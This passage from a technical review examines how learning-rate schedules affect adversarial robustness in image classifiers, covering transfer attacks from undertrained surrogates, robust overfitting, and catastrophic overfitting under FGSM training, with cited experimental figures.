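Dividing η by ten removes nine-tenths of this extra loss, so the weights settle closer to the bottom of the valley. Measurements in *Going Further* support this, since updates overshot the lowest point along their path more in the five epochs before each drop in η than in those just after it.

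Less jitter can lower the sharpness of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, although it would not change the curvature of a parabola. Nearer the bottom of the loss, the network classifies its training images more confidently, which shrinks the factor p(1 − p) in the two-class formula for the sharpness. If p, the probability of the wrong class, falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the factor falls from 0.16 to about 0.02, so the sharpness could drop to about an eighth of its value even if the scores responded just as strongly to the weights. The slow rise afterward would be expected from the higher limit.

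On this account, the sudden fall is partly a sign of greater confidence and does not show that the network has become harder to fool. The timing of the learning rate drop may have a more lasting effect. *SANE* (2023) lowered the rate to 0.02 at different points in training and found that later drops tended to give flatter final solutions, although the trend was weaker when the initial rate was high. If the loss at flatter solutions also changes less when the pixels change, a late drop should leave a network less vulnerable to FGSM than an early one.

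*Going Further* gives stronger evidence that sharpness affects transfer. It tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss before each update, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. With an unusually long move and the same learning-rate schedule, attacks made on fully trained surrogates fooled the targets 85.5% of the time. Each update required about twice as much computation.

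### Undertrained surrogates

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) had already found that partly trained surrogates produce more effective attacks than fully trained ones. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 30 and 60. Their main comparison used repeated FGSM with momentum at ε = 0.05. Attacks made with a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a separately trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.6%, and attacks made with a partly trained one reduced it to 2.2%. Against GoogLeNet, the figures were 26.6% and 5.6%. Partly trained surrogates also did better with single-step FGSM.

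When the attack was repeated with ResNet-18 surrogates trained at starting rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the best surrogate always came from epochs 30 to 35 or 60 to 65, just after the learning rate dropped. By epoch 30, the distance travelled in training, measured as learning rate times steps, was fifty times larger at a starting rate of 0.5 than at 0.01, so it cannot determine when the best surrogate appears.

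The advantage of intermediate surrogates persisted for batch sizes from 32 to 512 and for SGD without momentum. When the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, transfer went up and down with it. The effect was weaker with Adam, and it disappeared when the surrogate and target were both adversarially trained and robust.

Miller and Vosoughi offer two reasons for the peak. The surrogate's input gradients became much more similar to the target's just after the first drop in the learning rate, and in four of the five kinds of network, the loss curved least with respect to the pixels at the best epoch. The similarity often stayed high while transfer got worse, so it can't be the whole explanation. Growing curvature fits the later decline better, since a strongly curved loss can lead an attack to changes that fool only the surrogate.

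How long the target had trained mattered much less. When Miller and Vosoughi attacked versions of a ResNet-18 saved at many epochs, surrogates from epochs 20 to 40 worked well against almost every version. So stopping early or lowering the rate at a different time gave the target little protection against a well-chosen surrogate.

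## What does the learning rate do when the network is trained on adversarial images?

In adversarial training, a low learning rate late in the run can make a network less robust, even while it keeps improving on the training images. In the best-known case, robust accuracy rose just after the rate first dropped, then fell by eight percentage points. Networks trained on FGSM images can also lose all resistance to PGD within a few epochs while still resisting FGSM. The learning rate's role in this second failure is much less clear.

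### Two step sizes

Each update in adversarial training has two parts. An inner attack alters the training images to raise the current network's loss, and an outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

the largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) with no δᵢ larger than ε in size

Finding that largest value exactly is impractical for a big network, so PGD approximates it by repeating this step N times:

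δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), with each δᵢ then cut back to between −ε and ε

The outer update is an ordinary SGD step on the altered images. The learning rate η appears only in this update and is separate from the attack's step size α, which is measured in pixel brightness. Typical values for CIFAR-10 are N = 10 and α = 2/255. Increasing α directly changes the images the network trains on. Increasing η makes the weights respond more strongly to the same images and, unlike in standard training, also changes later images, because each new attack uses the updated weights.

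Training on images from a ten-step attack takes eleven gradient computations per update, compared with one for ordinary training. Training on FGSM images takes only two, which makes it attractive despite the risk of collapse.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reported a test on a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with many more filters per layer. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate falling from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD reached 56.8%. By the end it was 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling. Clean accuracy barely changed, going from 86.1% to 86.6%. The paper calls this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

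| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result came from further training a network that others had released. The network's accuracy was erratic, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points over the last five epochs.

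Gradient masking can't explain the decline, because it would make a network look more robust. The decline also appears under stronger attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.5% at its best epoch to 42.3% at the end of training.

Robust overfitting doesn't require a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, training started at 0.01 and robust accuracy peaked before the first drop. The ImageNet network in the table got worse at a constant rate of 0.001. A low rate seems to be enough for robust overfitting, whether training starts at that rate or reaches it later.

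### Changing the schedule

The 2020 paper also compared the two-drop schedule with four smoother ones, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

- The rate fell by 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs.
- The rate stayed at 0.1 for 100 epochs, fell in a straight line to 0.01 over the next 50, and stayed there.
- The rate followed a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero.
- The rate rose from zero to 0.2 and then fell back to zero (a cyclic schedule).

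None of these schedules prevented robust overfitting, and none reached as high a peak robust accuracy as the schedule with sudden drops. With the cyclic schedule, robust accuracy peaked near the end of training, but extending training from 200 to 300 epochs lowered both the best and the final robust accuracy.

A larger drop gave a higher peak. In these runs, the rate was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs:

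| Rate after the drop | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.7% |
| 0.03 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 53.3% |
| 0.008 | 53.9% |
| 0.006 | 54.0% |

The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap of more than three points between the first and last rows probably isn't. Robust accuracy still declined after its peak in all of these runs.

Stopping early was the most effective remedy that didn't need extra data. Setting aside 1,000 training images and keeping the network that did best on them under attack gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% at the best epoch on the test set. Networks trained to the end with cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, reached 51.2%, and those trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images, reached 50.9%. Adding unlabelled images to the training set and then picking the best epoch gave 59.8%.

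Robust overfitting can also distort comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers had considered a substantial improvement. The 2020 paper reached 57.7% under the same attack with ordinary adversarial training by using the network from the best epoch. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from comparing its early-stopped network with fully trained ones.

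### Memorising fragile patterns

Wang and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a contest between the attack and the weight updates. Suppose the attack adds a faint ship-like pattern to a training image of a cat. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit such details for every image, so some attacks keep succeeding and robust accuracy levels off. After the rate drops, the network can memorise that the ship-like pattern on this image goes with the label "cat".

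That lesson is wrong for new images. If the network now treats the pattern as evidence for a cat, an attack can make it mistake a real ship for a cat by strengthening a pattern the ship already has, without having to add anything cat-like.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support several parts of this account:

- Without a drop, robust overfitting did not appear by the end of training. When they dropped the rate, it followed immediately, whichever epoch they chose.
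- They varied the factor by which the rate fell at epoch 100, from 1 (no drop) to 20. Larger drops led to worse overfitting.
- They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. Without a drop, the later networks classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. After a drop, they got most of them right.
- After the drop, successful attacks on test images contained less and less of the class the network mistook them for.

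Wang and colleagues also tested the account by checking which classes the network confused. If the account is right, and training images of cats were often misclassified as ships before the learning rate drop, then test images of ships should more often be misclassified as cats afterward. They found this correlation, and it was close to zero without a drop. But similarity between classes could also produce it. Cats and dogs are easy to confuse in both directions, so when robust accuracy falls, both kinds of error may grow even if the network hasn't memorised any misleading patterns. Class similarity is a weaker explanation for the shrinking share of the wrong class in successful attacks.

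This account would also explain why standard training rarely shows the problem, since without an attack there are no misleading patterns to memorise. As Wang and colleagues raised the training ε from 0 to 20/255, overfitting grew until about 10/255 and then shrank, perhaps because the strongest attacks produced patterns that even a network trained at a low learning rate could not memorise.

If memorisation is the problem, a smaller drop in the learning rate should help, but in the 2020 results it also lowered the peak. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging the weights over recent updates. The averaged network did better with a twofold drop than with a tenfold one, and it overfitted only slightly. Averaging reduces fluctuations in the weights, as a lower rate does, so it may provide the benefit of a drop with less memorisation.

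Their full method, ReBAT, combines a smaller learning rate drop with averaging and an extra loss term that keeps the current network's predictions close to the averaged network's. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 51.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 51.2% at the end. The figures don't show how much of that gain came from the learning rate.

### Weight noise and sharpness

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, studied how the weights move rather than which patterns they encode. They derived an upper bound on the loss on new adversarial images, averaged over the distribution of weights that SGD's noise could produce. One term in the bound is half the sum of λσ² over the directions in which the weights can move, where λ is the curvature of the adversarial loss in each direction and σ² is the variance of the weights along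 it. The same variance therefore raises the bound more in directions where the curvature is higher.

If training has settled at a fixed learning rate, then for each direction

λσ² = ηγ / [(1 − μ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + μ))]

where γ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction and μ is the momentum. Between epochs 100 and 150, with the rate at 0.01, Xu and Zhang measured a fourfold rise in the largest curvatures and a twofold rise in the gradient noise. Here is what that implies for one direction with μ = 0.9 and invented starting values of λ = 10 and γ = 1:

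| Stage | η | λ | γ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Just after the drop | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Epoch 150 | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.11 |

The jitter shrinks as soon as the rate drops, which would explain the brief improvement. Later, the term grows again as the network moves into sharper regions. A curvature of 40 would have been unstable at the original rate, where the limit with momentum is 38.

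The formula explains the later decline less well. By epoch 150 in this example, λσ² has doubled but is still a sixth of its value before the drop. Most of this growth comes from the gradient noise. The rise in curvature contributes little because a steeper valley also confines the weights more tightly, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The batch size results raise another difficulty. Larger batches reduced the gradient noise and left the curvature about the same, so λσ² should have been smaller, but robust accuracy fell further late in training. Xu and Zhang attribute this to another term in the limit, which grows as the weights are confined to a smaller region. That is possible, but then different terms have to explain different experiments.

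The theory is incomplete, but the measurements differ between standard and adversarial training. With the same schedule, the largest curvatures in standard training rose after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell almost to zero when the rate reached 0.001. In adversarial training they kept rising. Part of the difference may be due to confidence, since a network that classifies its training images with near certainty has low sharpness under cross-entropy, and attacks make such certainty harder to reach.

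There is also some evidence that limiting sharpness helps. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights in a harmful direction before computing each update, much as SAM does. Xu and Zhang found that it limited curvature and gradient noise. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained with AWP had 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 49.9% at the end of training. But AWP left the training loss higher, so the network may simply have memorised less. The two explanations are compatible, since a low learning rate could let the network enter sharp regions and memorise fragile patterns there.

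### Sudden collapse under FGSM training

In catastrophic overfitting, a reasonably robust network trained on FGSM images loses almost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs. Unlike robust overfitting, which shows up only on new images under the same attack used in training, catastrophic overfitting also shows up on the training images when they are tested with a stronger attack than FGSM.

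In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that robustness depends heavily on the attack used to generate the training images. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs, with a cyclic learning rate that peaked at 0.2. The runs below differ only in the starting point and size of the FGSM step. The PGD test used 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

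| Starting point | Attack step α | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. It can then learn a loss that is low at the original image and at the end of the FGSM step but high in between. FGSM steps over this peak, while PGD's smaller steps can stop on it. A random start usually produces intermediate changes. But with a step size of α = 16/255, wherever a pixel's change starts between −8/255 and 8/255, it always ends at one of those limits, so the network again doesn't train on smaller changes.

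A collapsed network can therefore have high FGSM accuracy and no real robustness. This is an extreme form of gradient masking, so FGSM accuracy alone can't show which learning rate is best for adversarial training.

Wong and colleagues partly rescued the failing runs by attacking a batch of training images with five steps of PGD and stopping training when accuracy on them suddenly fell. When the training attack started from the original image, early stopping gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended so soon.

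### Does the learning rate affect the collapse?

Wong and colleagues observed that some learning-rate schedules and training lengths make collapse more likely. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports an example in which training with a random start and α = 10/255, which had worked in the 30-epoch cyclic run, collapsed when it lasted 200 epochs with two sudden drops in the learning rate. Reducing α to 7/255 prevented the collapse. But the two schedules differ in both length and shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

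de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, saw something similar with GradAlign, a method that prevents collapse by penalising input gradients that change direction near an image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its default setting failed on the long schedule, and they had to make the penalty about three times as strong.

Their own method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each image before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the total perturbation to ε. It did not collapse on the long schedule, but it showed robust overfitting: accuracy under PGD fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% at the end of training. The 30-epoch schedule finished at 48.1%, so even with early stopping, the longer run was only 0.4 percentage points better.

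While debugging their ImageNet training, de Jorge and colleagues accidentally changed the learning rate schedule. The original schedule raised the rate to 0.4 in the first epoch and then lowered it steadily to 0.04 over the next five. The changed schedule dropped the rate straight from 0.4 to 0.04 and kept it there for those five epochs, which cut the sum of the rates over that period by about four-fifths. Both clean and robust accuracy improved for N-FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, but ordinary FGSM training and FGSM with a random start did not benefit.

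De Jorge and colleagues suggest that tuning the schedule might help prevent collapse. The accidental change is weak evidence for this, since they give no figures for the improvement and the methods most prone to collapse didn't benefit. The change also makes the methods harder to compare. At 6/255, N-FGSM with the new schedule had 17.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.5% for FGSM with a random start, and some of that small lead may come from the schedule.

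Newer results suggest that the starting weights matter a great deal. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned an already robust Swin transformer for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. Plain FGSM training, which starts each attack from the original image, did not collapse at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. At 8/255, its best robust accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of PGD training. But a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no resistance to PGD.

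When Zhao and Bagchi adjusted all of the transformer's weights, FGSM training collapsed at 16/255, but when they trained only the last layer, it remained stable up to 32/255. They attribute this stability to the robust starting weights and the limits on how much the network's features can change. If they are right, a small learning rate might also delay collapse by keeping the weights near a good starting point, but the weights of a network trained from scratch have to move a long way before the network is useful.

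The comparisons so far all change something besides the learning rate, such as the length of training, the attack or the starting weights. A controlled test would use the same FGSM attack, number of epochs and schedule shape at several peak rates, and record when accuracy under PGD collapses. It would also need runs whose learning rates add up to the same total over training, because a network trained at a low rate might avoid collapse only because it hasn't trained for long enough.

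### Why advice from standard training does not carry over

Under standard training, Zimmer and Karame's networks were about equally robust to query attacks at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In adversarial training, rates above 0.1 did worse. These results from the 2020 paper are for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the rate falling to 0.01 at epoch 100:

| Starting rate | Best robust accuracy under PGD |
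|---|---|
| 0.06 | 52.6% |
| 0.08 | 53.3% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% |
| 0.5 | 49.0% |

A higher starting rate also meant a larger drop in the learning rate during training, but the larger drop is unlikely to explain the loss, because lowering the final rate also made the drop larger and had raised the peak. All the starting rates in the table are fairly high, so it doesn't show what would happen at 0.001.

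Clean accuracy is also a worse guide to robustness in adversarial training than in standard training. In Zimmer and Karame's standard training runs, clean accuracy mostly rose along with robustness to query attacks. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial training, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.7% between its most robust epoch and the end of training, while its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by five percentage points. Choosing an epoch by clean accuracy would therefore favour a less robust network.

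Longer training without adversarial images eventually made some of Humayun and colleagues' networks more robust, but long adversarial training at a low learning rate usually reduces robustness.

The best schedule may also depend on the strength of the training attack, ε. Xu and Zhang found that a larger training ε raised both the sharpness and the gradient noise, so a learning rate that works at 4/255 may not work at 12/255. It is safer to tune the learning rate and the stopping point together at the intended ε, using accuracy under PGD on held-out images.
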